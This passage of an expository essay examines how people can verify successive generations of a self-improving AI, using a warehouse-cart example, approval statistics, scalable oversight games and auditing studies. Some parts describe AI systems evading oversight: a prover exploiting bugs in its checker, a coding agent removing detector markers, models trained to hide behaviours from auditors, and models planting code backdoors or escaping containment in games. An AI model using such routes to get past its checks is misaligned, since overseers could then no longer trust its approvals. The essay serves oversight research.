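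The first is freedom in the specification. A compiler's specification has to allow many different translations of the same program, or the compiler could never improve, but a hostile system could choose the worst of them. In the warehouse, a rule that lets carts wait anywhere more than a metre from a person also lets ten of them block the fire exit. The proposed remedy is to have the system commit to one complete way of behaving from a list that people have examined, so that it may surprise people when it makes that choice but not every time it acts.

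Timing is the other problem, because the usual theorem about a compiler covers what a program outputs but not how long it takes. If a new compiler makes C2's braking routine 0.3 seconds slower, a cart moving at 2 metres per second travels another 60 centimetres before it brakes, even though the compiler's proof of correctness is still valid.

### What undecidability rules out

Some limits apply to every method of proof. A controller could keep the cart parked while it runs an unrelated program M, then drive straight ahead if M finishes. To decide whether this controller is safe, a checker would have to decide whether M finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every M. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953, proving that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether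 it has that property.

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must answer correctly about every program it could receive. K avoids this limit by accepting only programs that come with a valid proof and rejecting the rest, including some that are safe. This is a sensible trade-off, because wrongly rejecting a controller delays the warehouse, while wrongly accepting one could kill someone. D2 can also write programs in a style that makes proofs easier, for instance by giving every loop a fixed maximum length. Schmidhuber accepts the same limitation in the Gödel machine, which ignores improvements that it cannot prove useful.

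Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. He models a self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. His central theorem is that, for certain rules Φ, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the step to its successor preserves safety. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem directly to the property "this step preserves safety", which some programs have and others lack.

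The theorem assumes that a program which never produces any output is unsafe. It therefore doesn't cover the one-metre rule, because a controller that never issues a command never moves the cart and so is safe. Extending the theorem to this rule is easy, since the proof needs only one program whose safety status survives the step and one whose status does not. The theorem also assumes that two programs with the same behaviour always have successors with the same behaviour. Real redesign works on source code, so two design systems that behave alike today may be revised into very different ones.

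The bigger problem is Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample is a series of controllers that all keep the same proven braking routine, which overrides everything else, while generation n also shows the number n on the cart's display. The behaviour changes at every generation, yet a short induction proves that all the controllers keep the rule. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem need not apply once engineers restrict the kinds of change that a system may make to itself, though he reasonably counts the restriction as a sacrifice of generality.

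He also proved that any checker that observes a system on finitely many inputs, and passes it whenever those go well, can approve every generation of a system that is unsafe throughout, because the system can behave correctly on the inputs the checker will observe and badly on the others. The theorem is correct and is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not apply to K, which reads the program and its proof. A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that doubling any whole number gives an even number without doubling each one.

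Limiting the system to finite hardware only partly helps. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an exhaustive search can, in principle, settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but that by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot no algorithm can do this for all finite configurations at once. The warehouse needs a proof only for the carts it has bought, but even a controller with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, so engineers would still need a proof that covers many states together.

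### What does "a person within one metre" mean?

A proof can show that a program satisfies a formal statement, but writing a statement that captures the intended rule is a separate problem, and harder than it looks. A first attempt might require the cart's speed to be zero whenever a person is within one metre. A moving cart cannot stop instantly, so the engineers have to replace this with a requirement that a controller can meet, such as starting to brake early enough.

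Let v be the cart's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, b the rate at which they slow the cart, and w the highest speed at which a person approaches. The cart takes τ + v/b seconds to stop. If it is to stop while the person is still at least a metre away, it must begin braking when their distance is

d = 1 + vτ + v²/(2b) + w(τ + v/b)

The middle two terms are the distance the cart covers, and the last is the distance the person covers. The table uses invented figures, with a delay of 0.2 seconds throughout.

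| Cart speed | Braking | Person's speed | Must start braking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s | 3.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s | 4.2 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s | 6.0 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² (wet floor) | 1.5 m/s | 6.7 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m |

D2 might prove that C2 always brakes by 4.2 metres, and K would rightly accept the proof. If someone then runs towards the cart at 3 metres per second, the cart will still be moving when they are a metre away. The theorem is still true, because it applies only if nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second. Lowering that figure to 1 metre per second would let the cart brake later, save time on every trip and make the proof no harder. The assumptions therefore have to be as far out of D2's reach as K is, because a builder that may edit them can prove almost anything safe.

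The word "person" is harder to define formally than the metre. A controller receives camera images and range readings, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a person. Proofs usually add another assumption, that the detector reports everyone within 4.2 metres. If D2 has trained a detector that misses kneeling workers, that assumption is false and the proof does not guarantee their safety. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about proof in an uncertain world by adding axioms about probability. An axiom could set the detector's miss rate at one person in 10,000, but that number would have to come from trials with real people.

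Proving that a trained detector works would mean proving something about a neural network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, showing for instance that certain inputs never lead to certain advice. Each network had 300 units that could be either on or off, which makes about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and their method ruled out most of these without trying them. Researchers have since handled larger networks, mainly for narrow properties, such as whether tiny changes to an image can alter its label. There is no comparable proof that a large language model will keep a rule like the one-metre rule, let alone that it will write only programs that keep it, both because such a model is so large and because nobody can write down the formal statement to prove.

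Engineers can sometimes prove that a safeguard around the network works, instead of proving it of the network itself. In this approach, which Gumbau Mezquita calls *shielding*, a simple monitor whose behaviour people can fully analyse overrides the learned system. A cart could have a range sensor and a proven braking routine that stops it for any object, whatever the trained detector reports. The same routine can serve every later generation, as long as no redesign removes it or makes the cart heavier than the proof assumes. But a cart that brakes 4.2 metres before every pallet is of little use in a narrow aisle. Driving at half a metre per second cuts that distance to 1.8 metres but slows deliveries. The warehouse's managers also have to resist the next request to remove stops that seem needless.

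### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the main objection to such proofs was the labor of writing them. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took around 20 person-years. No company would do that much work for each of 50 generations of cart controller. Schmidhuber's own list of common questions includes the objection that AI systems cannot prove anything difficult without human help at the crucial points.

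That objection is much weaker as of late 2026, because AI systems can write long formal proofs with little help. The arrangement with K is particularly well suited to such proofs, since K's check is the same whether a proof comes from a mathematician or from a machine that nobody trusts. Proofs also have an advantage over tests when D2 revises a controller. An AI system can try to repair the old proof, and K will recheck all of it in a fraction of the time that 30,000 new trials would take.

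When proofs become easy to produce, safety depends more on the other parts of the process, including the checker K. A person who writes a proof is trying to show that a controller is safe, but an AI system rewarded for every proof K accepts may exploit a bug in K instead. The coding agent that removed the markers its detector relied on did something very similar. K therefore has to be small and, preferably, proven correct, and running a second checker written by different people takes little extra effort.

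The formal statement also needs closer reading than before. Suppose that an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, and that its assumptions contradict each other. For example, it might assume both that the detector sees every person at 4.2 metres and that it sees nothing beyond 4 metres. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so every controller would pass, and K would be right to accept each proof. A person who reads only the last line, "C2 keeps the one-metre rule", would not notice the contradiction. One easy precaution is to ask the same AI system to prove that X, the controller that ignores its sensors, is also safe. If K accepts that proof, either the specification or K is faulty.

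## How can a long series of approvals be kept from drifting?

Nobody can yet prove that a trained detector recognises people, so when D2 retrains one, engineers have to approve the new version on its test scores. Judging one version this way is routine statistics, but judging 50 in a row is harder because small losses and risks add up. Biostatisticians have studied this problem in medical software, where companies want to keep retraining products that doctors already use.

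### A small loss, allowed twenty times

Researchers often run drug trials to test whether a new treatment is nearly as good as the existing one, because the new one may be cheaper or easier to take. In these *non-inferiority* trials, they choose a margin in advance, and the new treatment passes if the data show convincingly that it is worse by less than that margin. A checker can test a new version of a program the same way, by comparing it with the *incumbent*, the version now in use.

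Suppose the first detector finds 95 per cent of people, and the checker allows each new version a margin of one percentage point below the version it replaces. The second version may then find 94 per cent and the third 93 per cent. After 20 approvals the detector may find only 75 per cent of people, although every version was within the margin. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

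A series of approved versions is unlikely to lose the whole one-point margin at every step, because a test with a 5 per cent error rate would pass a version that is exactly one point worse only about 5 per cent of the time. But given enough data, the test will nearly always pass a version that is half a point worse, and 40 such steps also add up to a loss of 20 points. Collecting more data does not prevent this, because each loss really is within the margin.

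### Six approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated software that decides whether a patient has a disease. They scored it on the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is at most five points worse on either score and better on at least one. Requiring some improvement does not prevent bio-creep, because a series of updates can trade one score against the other at a small loss each time.

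They compared six policies:

- *Fixed*: keep the original version.
- *Blind*: approve every update.
- *Reset*: test each update against the incumbent.
- *Baseline*: test each update against the original.
- *BAC*, for "bad approval count": test each update against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
- *BABR*, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios": make the same comparisons, but allow more risk after a version has proved better than the last benchmark.

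In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse switched with each proposal. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the final scores, which were nearly the same for ill and healthy patients.

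| Policy | Slow decline | Improvement, then swings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79% | 70% |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71% |
| Reset | 72% | 80% |
| Baseline | 78% | 75% |
| BAC | 78% | 80% |
| BABR | 78% | 80% |

Reset lost seven points in the slow decline after approving only about nine updates. Baseline avoided that but did badly in the second simulation, where it approved about 42 updates. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, an update that made it much worse could still pass a comparison with the original. Testing against every approved version prevents both failures.

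The stricter policies are slower to adopt good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the average score over the run was 75 per cent under BAC, 77 per cent under Reset and 79 per cent under Blind. BAC limits bad approvals only within its window, so it allows about two on average over 150 steps. A window covering the whole future would limit the total, but the policy would use up its allowance and then approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

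These results assume that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, BAC finished at 63 per cent, while the unchanged original would have scored 77 per cent. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) addressed this by letting the software decline to answer, for a fixed penalty. A cart could decline by stopping and calling for a person. Her method gives more weight to approval strategies that have worked well so far, and makes the software decline more often when performance keeps dropping. The average loss then stays within a small margin of the penalty for declining, provided conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step and somebody supplies correct answers for a fresh sample of cases.

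### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require companies to lock medical software before selling it, and reviewed later updates separately. In 2019 it proposed letting companies describe future updates, and how they would test them, in advance. Feng points out that the proposal had no specific rules for deciding which updates pass.

The proposal developed into the *predetermined change control plan*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer includes the plan in its first marketing application and can then make the authorised changes without another application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely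 impact. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025.

Such a plan limits the kinds of change a company can make without a new review, which rules out some forms of drift. Whether it prevents bio-creep depends on the validation method. Suppose two manufacturers promise that no update will lose more than one point of accuracy. The first compares each update with the version it replaces, and the second compares it with the version that the FDA reviewed. After 20 updates, the first plan permits a total loss of 20 points and the second a loss of one. To control drift, a plan has to specify the version used for comparison and the source of fresh test data, and limit the total risk of wrong approvals.

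### A fixed budget for wrong approvals

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and limit the chance that the machine will *ever* adopt a change that is not an improvement. Their method has no margin. A candidate that is slightly worse than the incumbent, or exactly as good, counts as a wrong approval. Each approval follows these steps:

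1. The builder proposes a candidate, which the checker may screen on development data.
2. The checker freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Before seeing any results, the checker sets aside an error allowance α(k) for the kth test.
4. Both versions run on the same n fresh cases, each scored from 0 to 1. The checker adopts the candidate if its average advantage is greater than √(2 ln(1/α(k))/n).
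5. The checker records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it passes step 4 with probability at most α(k). The union bound then covers the whole series:

P(any wrong approval) ≤ α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … ≤ δ

The builder can use the first 19 results to design its twentieth candidate, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it. If the scoring rule never changes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the total error budget, every adopted change is a real improvement and so the true average score never falls.

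When nobody knows how long the chain will be, the allowances have to shrink fast enough for an endless series to stay within the budget. One suitable schedule is

α(k) = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most of the terms in the sum cancel, and the first K allowances add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always below 0.05.

Smaller allowances require more evidence. Let μ be the candidate's true advantage and β the acceptable chance of rejecting it by bad luck. Wu and colleagues show that this many cases are enough:

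n ≥ (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α(k)) + √ln(1/β))²

For a true gain of two points (μ = 0.02) and a 90 per cent chance of detecting it (β = 0.1), the formula gives:

| Test | Error allowance | Sufficient number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 59,000 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 92,000 |
| 50th | 0.00002 | 116,000 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 126,000 |
| 10,000th | 0.0000000005 | 189,000 |

The allowance is about 5,000 times smaller at the hundredth test than at the first, but the sample only roughly doubles, because sample size depends on the logarithm of the allowance. If engineers knew that the chain would end after 50 tests, they could give each test an equal allowance of 0.001 and use about 86,000 cases every time. The size of the gain affects the sample much more, since detecting a gain of one point instead of two takes four times as many cases.

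A checker that never increased its sample size would gradually stop approving anything. With 59,000 cases, a candidate at the hundredth test needs a measured gain of 2.03 points to pass, so one with a true gain of two points would usually fail. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence from one test has a fixed upper limit and the allowances have a finite sum, the checker will approve only finitely many changes, however long the chain runs.

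### What the budget costs in practice

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that estimates areas under curves, with seven possible levels of precision and 36 problems to solve. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each, a quick screening on eight cases led to at least one wrong approval in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the error budget, no run had a wrong approval. The final score was only slightly higher, at 77.7 per cent against 75.8, and the runs used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate for each proposal and no overall budget also made no wrong approvals, and it used slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget did.

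The next experiment used simulated candidates whose true effects were known. With the budget, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs included a wrong approval, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent with the ordinary test. Nearly all of the difference came from approving changes that had no effect, which does little damage. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was 0.10, runs with the budget accepted about 0.3 useful changes on average, compared with about 1.3 for runs with the ordinary test.

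Wu and colleagues then trained an image classifier and considered two updates, testing each on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first improved accuracy by 11.9 points and passed. The second, trained from the newly adopted version, had gained 0.4 points on the development images but lost 0.02 points in the test and failed. On another set of images it was 0.04 points better than the adopted version, so the test had rejected a negligible improvement. These two decisions show that the procedure can run with a real model, but not how often it would err over a long chain. Wu and colleagues also no longer count some of their earlier training results as certified improvements, because the reported lower bounds were below zero.

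### Limiting the share of bad approvals

A checker designed to avoid even one wrong approval will turn down many good updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method called TRUST that instead limits the expected share of approvals that are bad. TRUST counts an approval as bad if the new version is worse than the current one by at least a chosen margin.

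TRUST uses a test that works like a series of bets. The checker starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on each comparison, at odds that give no expected profit if the candidate is unacceptable. For an unacceptable candidate, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. The checker can therefore check the results after every comparison and approve the candidate as soon as the money reaches that amount.

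The allowance α grows with the number of updates approved so far, because one more bad approval is a smaller share of a longer list. If a limit of 30 per cent is split equally over 30 rounds, the first candidate's allowance is 0.01, and after nine approvals the next candidate's is 0.10. A language model can raise or lower the allowance before each test, depending on how promising the update looks. Its poor judgements may waste the budget, but the guarantee still holds.

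Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that revise their own instructions, memory and workflow, using two language models and three sets of tasks, with five runs of each combination. They compared it with a *greedy* checker, which approved every update that scored higher on the validation examples. On average, 45.59 per cent of the updates the greedy checker approved brought no improvement on separate test examples, compared with 2.78 per cent under TRUST. The agents' scores rose by an average of 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy checker, under which they rose quickly and then fell back slightly.

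TRUST's guarantee is far weaker than the measured 2.78 per cent. Gao and colleagues set the limit at 30 per cent and the margin at ten points, so the theorem guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30 per cent of approved updates will lose ten points or more. The reported standard errors imply that all of TRUST's measured errors came from two of the 30 runs. The agents also started with deliberate weaknesses, which made large early improvements easy to find. PACE, which tests each update separately at a 5 per cent error rate, approved an even smaller share of non-improving updates, about 1.1 per cent, but its average gain was lower, at 22.4 points.

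Two versions of the statistical Gödel machine approved only three updates in all their runs combined. Each test had at most 40 examples. With so few, the formula in step 4 requires a measured gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last, even with the generous total error budget of 0.5 that Gao and colleagues gave these versions. The comparison shows that a strict limit is impractical with 40 examples, but it provides little evidence of how one would perform with 59,000.

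### When test examples wear out

These guarantees need fresh evidence for each approval, but test examples are expensive, so developers reuse them. Suppose a builder makes 100 equally good candidates and keeps the one with the highest score on 40 examples. Luck probably inflated that score, and a checker that uses the same examples will get the same inflated result. A builder that studies its failures on the examples can also tailor the next candidate to those examples.

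A small sample can mislead a checker even before anyone reuses it. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote programs from text descriptions. An update added an instruction to stop once the program would pass the first example in the description. The score on 40 validation problems rose from 60.5 to 64.5 per cent, so the greedy checker approved the update, but the score on 300 other problems fell from 75 to 67 per cent. One of the new programs calculated days off correctly for a year made up of whole weeks, like the one in the first example, but not for other years.

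TRUST compensates for reuse by raising the standard of evidence when an example has probably appeared in an earlier test. In the main experiments, each round drew 40 examples from a pool of 200, so about 89 per cent of the pool had been used after ten rounds. For a fully used pool, the candidate must show it is less than eight points worse than the incumbent, instead of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the size of this correction by hand and have no method for calculating it from data. In one setting, removing it raised the share of non-improving approvals from 10 to 23 per cent. Tripling it cut the share to zero but reduced the gain from 11.6 to 7.1 points.

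Wu and colleagues handle the reuse of test images by limiting their claims to the fixed pool the images came from. The checker made new random draws from that pool only after freezing the candidate, so the test is valid even if some images have appeared before.

### What each guarantee allows

The methods limit different things. The table applies the settings above to a chain of 50 approvals, one at each time step.

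| Method | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority against the incumbent, one-point margin | The loss at each approval | A total loss of 50 points |
| BAC | Expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps | Fewer than one bad approval on average |
| Statistical Gödel machine, δ = 0.05 | Chance of any approval without a gain | A 5 per cent chance of one or more |
| TRUST, 30 per cent limit, ten-point margin | Expected share of approvals that lose ten points or more | 15 such approvals on average, plus smaller losses in the others |

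A limit on the share of bad approvals is reasonable if mistakes do little harm and later updates can make up for them, as when an agent revises its method of answering quiz questions. It is a poor fit for a rule when a single breach could kill someone. If one approved update in 50 drops the one-metre rule, the share of bad approvals is 2 per cent, well within TRUST's limit, yet every later cart may lack the rule. Adding harmless updates would lower the share further without making anyone safer. Feng and colleagues anticipated a similar trick, in which a manufacturer alternates between two versions that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other. BABR therefore gives credit only for versions that have proved superior, whereas TRUST gives credit for every approval.

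For a grave breach, even a 5 per cent chance over the whole chain may be too high. Cutting the total budget from 0.05 to 0.0001, a factor of 500, less than doubles the number of cases needed for the first test in the earlier example, from about 59,000 to about 109,000. But the budget covers only bad luck in drawing the cases, so a breach that involves kneeling people could still go undetected if the simulator includes none.

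An average score can also hide the breach. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a kneeling person, and C1 stops correctly in 90 per cent of those. If C2 never stops for a kneeling person, its average score falls by only 0.09 points, which a two-point improvement elsewhere outweighs. The statistical Gödel machine would correctly certify C2 as better on average. The checker could score encounters with kneeling people separately, as Feng and colleagues suggest for groups of patients, but somebody would first have to think of that group.

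A certificate also covers only the object the checker tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish approving a trained model from approving the procedure that trained it, and the same distinction applies to C2 and D2. To approve D2, the checker must count each controller D2 writes as one case. By the formula, a first approval based on a two-point gain would require testing 59,000 controllers, each on its own set of encounters.

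### Measuring against the original rule

Each generation only needs to follow the one-metre rule as well as the last, so the statistical Gödel machine's demand for a gain is awkward here. If C1 breaks the rule in one encounter in 10,000, even a perfect C2 could improve on that by only 0.0001, and the formula would require about 2.4 billion encounters. The more exact test from the image experiment, which counts only the cases where the two versions get different results, would need about 93,000. But a C2 that is just as safe as C1 and delivers faster would almost always fail, because it has no safety gain to show.

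Engineers could instead test every controller against the same absolute limit, such as fewer than one breach in 10,000 encounters, and compare it with the incumbent only on delivery speed. Losses of safety then cannot build up beyond the limit, whatever the incumbent does, but the chance of a wrong approval still grows with the number of tests. A controller just over the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the usual 30,000 encounters without a breach. If all 50 controllers in a chain were like that, there would be a 92 per cent chance of approving at least one. Dividing a total error budget of 5 per cent equally among the tests allows each a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong approval, which requires about 69,000 encounters without a breach. The whole chain then needs roughly 3.5 million encounters instead of 1.5 million.

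The absolute limit has the same weakness as the Baseline policy. If C10 breaks the rule once in a million encounters, C11 can break it nearly 100 times as often and still pass. To keep the improvement, a checker can also compare each new version with the safest one approved so far, allowing a small margin.

All of this works only if the builder cannot alter the scoring rule, the test cases, the record of used allowances or the choice of comparison version. Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer, much like the small proof checker K, and let the machine modify only what lies outside it. Even a restart could defeat the budget by resetting the test count to one, because the next candidate would again get an allowance of 0.025. People will sometimes have good reason to change the protected layer, for instance when heavier carts arrive and the old encounters no longer represent the warehouse.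 The earlier certificates do not cover such a change, so it needs its own approval, and engineers must retest the current controller under the new rule before comparing any candidate with it.

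## Can a weaker checker vouch for a stronger machine?

An error budget limits wrong approvals only if somebody can tell whether each trial went well. A tape measure is enough for a trial with a cart and a dummy. Judging the work of D20, a design system twenty generations on, is much harder because no engineer can follow it. Another AI system might be able to, but the engineers would need a reason to trust that system. In a common proposal, people check a modest system, that system helps them check a slightly stronger one, and each system that passes becomes a checker for the next.

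### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed an early version of this plan as a way to train a model on questions that are too big for any person to answer or mark. They called it *iterated amplification*, and it works as a loop:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
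3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, without the splitting.
5. The loop starts again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns those answers, then helps the person answer slightly harder questions, and learns those answers too. If all goes well, it eventually approximates a huge team of copies of the person. In the warehouse, "Will this cart stop for everybody?" might be split into three questions: whether the detector reports a worker at 4.2 metres, whether the brakes act within 0.2 seconds of the report, and whether anything can override the brakes.

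Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, so its random early answers did no lasting damage. The loop needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers expect that learning to split questions will take fewer examples on real tasks too, because splitting a question is easier than solving it unaided.

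But in these experiments a fixed program split the questions, so the results give no evidence that people can split real questions well. The trained model may also reach its answers by a completely different method from the splitting used to train it, so engineers who had approved every split would still not know how the finished model decides that a cart is safe.

### A rating for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the staged plan into a calculation. In what they call *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model in the next step. They treat each step as a game between a checker, the Guard, and an opponent that tries to get past it, the Houdini. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with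 probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 76 per cent when it leads by 200 points, and 91 per cent when it leads by 400.

Each model also has a rating for general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a particular game stays flat until the model has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps. The slope of the line can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

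Two gaps describe the whole climb. The general gap, g, is the difference in overall ability between the first Guard and the final target. The domain gap, d, is the target's rating as a Houdini minus the first Guard's rating as a Guard. If n equal steps cover the climb and both slopes are 1, the Houdini's lead is the same at every step:

H − G = d − g + g/n

Every step has to succeed, so the chain succeeds with probability

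P(chain) = (1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))⁻ⁿ

This is the survival formula again, except that the risk at each step now depends on how many steps there are.

### Why extra steps can help or hurt

The table shows the results for a general gap of 400.

| Steps | Each step, d = 0 | Whole chain, d = 0 | Each step, d = 400 | Whole chain, d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
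| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 44% | 0.03% |

The important quantity is the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the *same* general ability, g − d, which is 400 points when d is 0. One big step uses up the whole lead, while a step of 200 points leaves the Guard 200 ahead. Smaller steps preserve more of the lead, but even a tiny step fails about 9 per cent of the time, so a long series of them eventually fails, and two steps are best here.

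When d is 400, the Guard has no lead over an equally able Houdini and is behind any stronger one. Its chance of winning stays below 50 per cent however small the step, so each extra step adds another game that it will probably lose.

Engels and colleagues also find the best number of steps when the Guard's lead is very large. Each step then rarely fails, and the total risk is roughly proportional to n × 10^(g/400n), where n is the number of steps and g is the general gap. This risk is smallest when n = g × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap. For a gap of 1,500 points, the best number is nine.

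If the skill of the Guards (the checkers) rises faster with general capability than that of the Houdinis (the models trying to evade them), checking gets easier further up the chain and longer chains work better. If the Houdinis' skill rises faster, the Guards' lead shrinks with every step, and it is better to stop adding steps after a certain point.

### What four games found

To estimate real slopes, Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games against one another between February and April 2025, though not every model played every game. They fitted ratings to the results and straight lines to the ratings, then calculated the best possible chain for a target 400 points above the first Guard.

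| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hostile player in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a planted fault | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

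The figure for debate is much better than the others partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

These percentages are not forecasts. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so every figure in the last column, which assumes a 400-point gap, is an extrapolation. The ratings are also a rough measure of ability, because they come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. The models played hostile roles because they were told to. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided who had won. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot, so the Houdinis' steep slope does not mean that they got better at hiding them.

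Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps and multiplied their success rates. In a real chain the steps could affect one another. If two steps each succeed 76 per cent of the time and always fail together, the chain succeeds 76 per cent of the time, not the 58 per cent that multiplying gives. If a bad model is promoted and then checks badly, the later steps will be less reliable than you would expect from their ratings.

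### Does passing make a model trustworthy?

The calculation assumes that when a Guard wins, its opponent becomes a reliable Guard for the next step. But in Mafia or Backdoor Code, a Guard wins by catching a hostile player, which is a reason to reject that player rather than make it the next Guard. Engineers would have to retrain the model and then find out whether retraining had removed the fault or only its signs. None of the four games includes this stage.

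If a checker instead finds nothing wrong, the value of that result depends on how often it catches real faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

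The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits using conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. That tool worked more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but much less often on those that had learned it from example conversations. Some other tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but did not help the agent, which used them too little, could not pick out the relevant results, or failed to work out what they meant.

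Suppose one successor in ten has a hidden fault, and the auditor catches 58 per cent of the faulty ones and never rejects a sound one. Out of 100 candidates, 90 sound ones and about four faulty ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the risk of a hidden fault from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent, which is useful but hardly enough to justify letting the successor approve the next one unsupervised. If the auditor could only converse with the candidates, the risk would be 6.7 per cent. A stronger auditor would probably do better, but every model this one investigated had something to find, and engineers examining D20 would not have that advantage.

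A model that passes a test of whether it keeps the one-metre rule may still be bad at noticing when other systems break it, so engineers have to test that ability too.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Engineers could ask several models to examine D20 and go with the majority. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such a vote is worth. Their judges were language models that had to pick the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much independent evidence as

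n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges who err independently. For ten judges built from five open models, ρ was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 judges. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons, counting every vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better when a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

Better judges made more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong 8 per cent of the time with that correlation, when one is wrong the other is too in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 comparison of language models with another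 kind of automated judge, found correlated errors between the two kinds as well.

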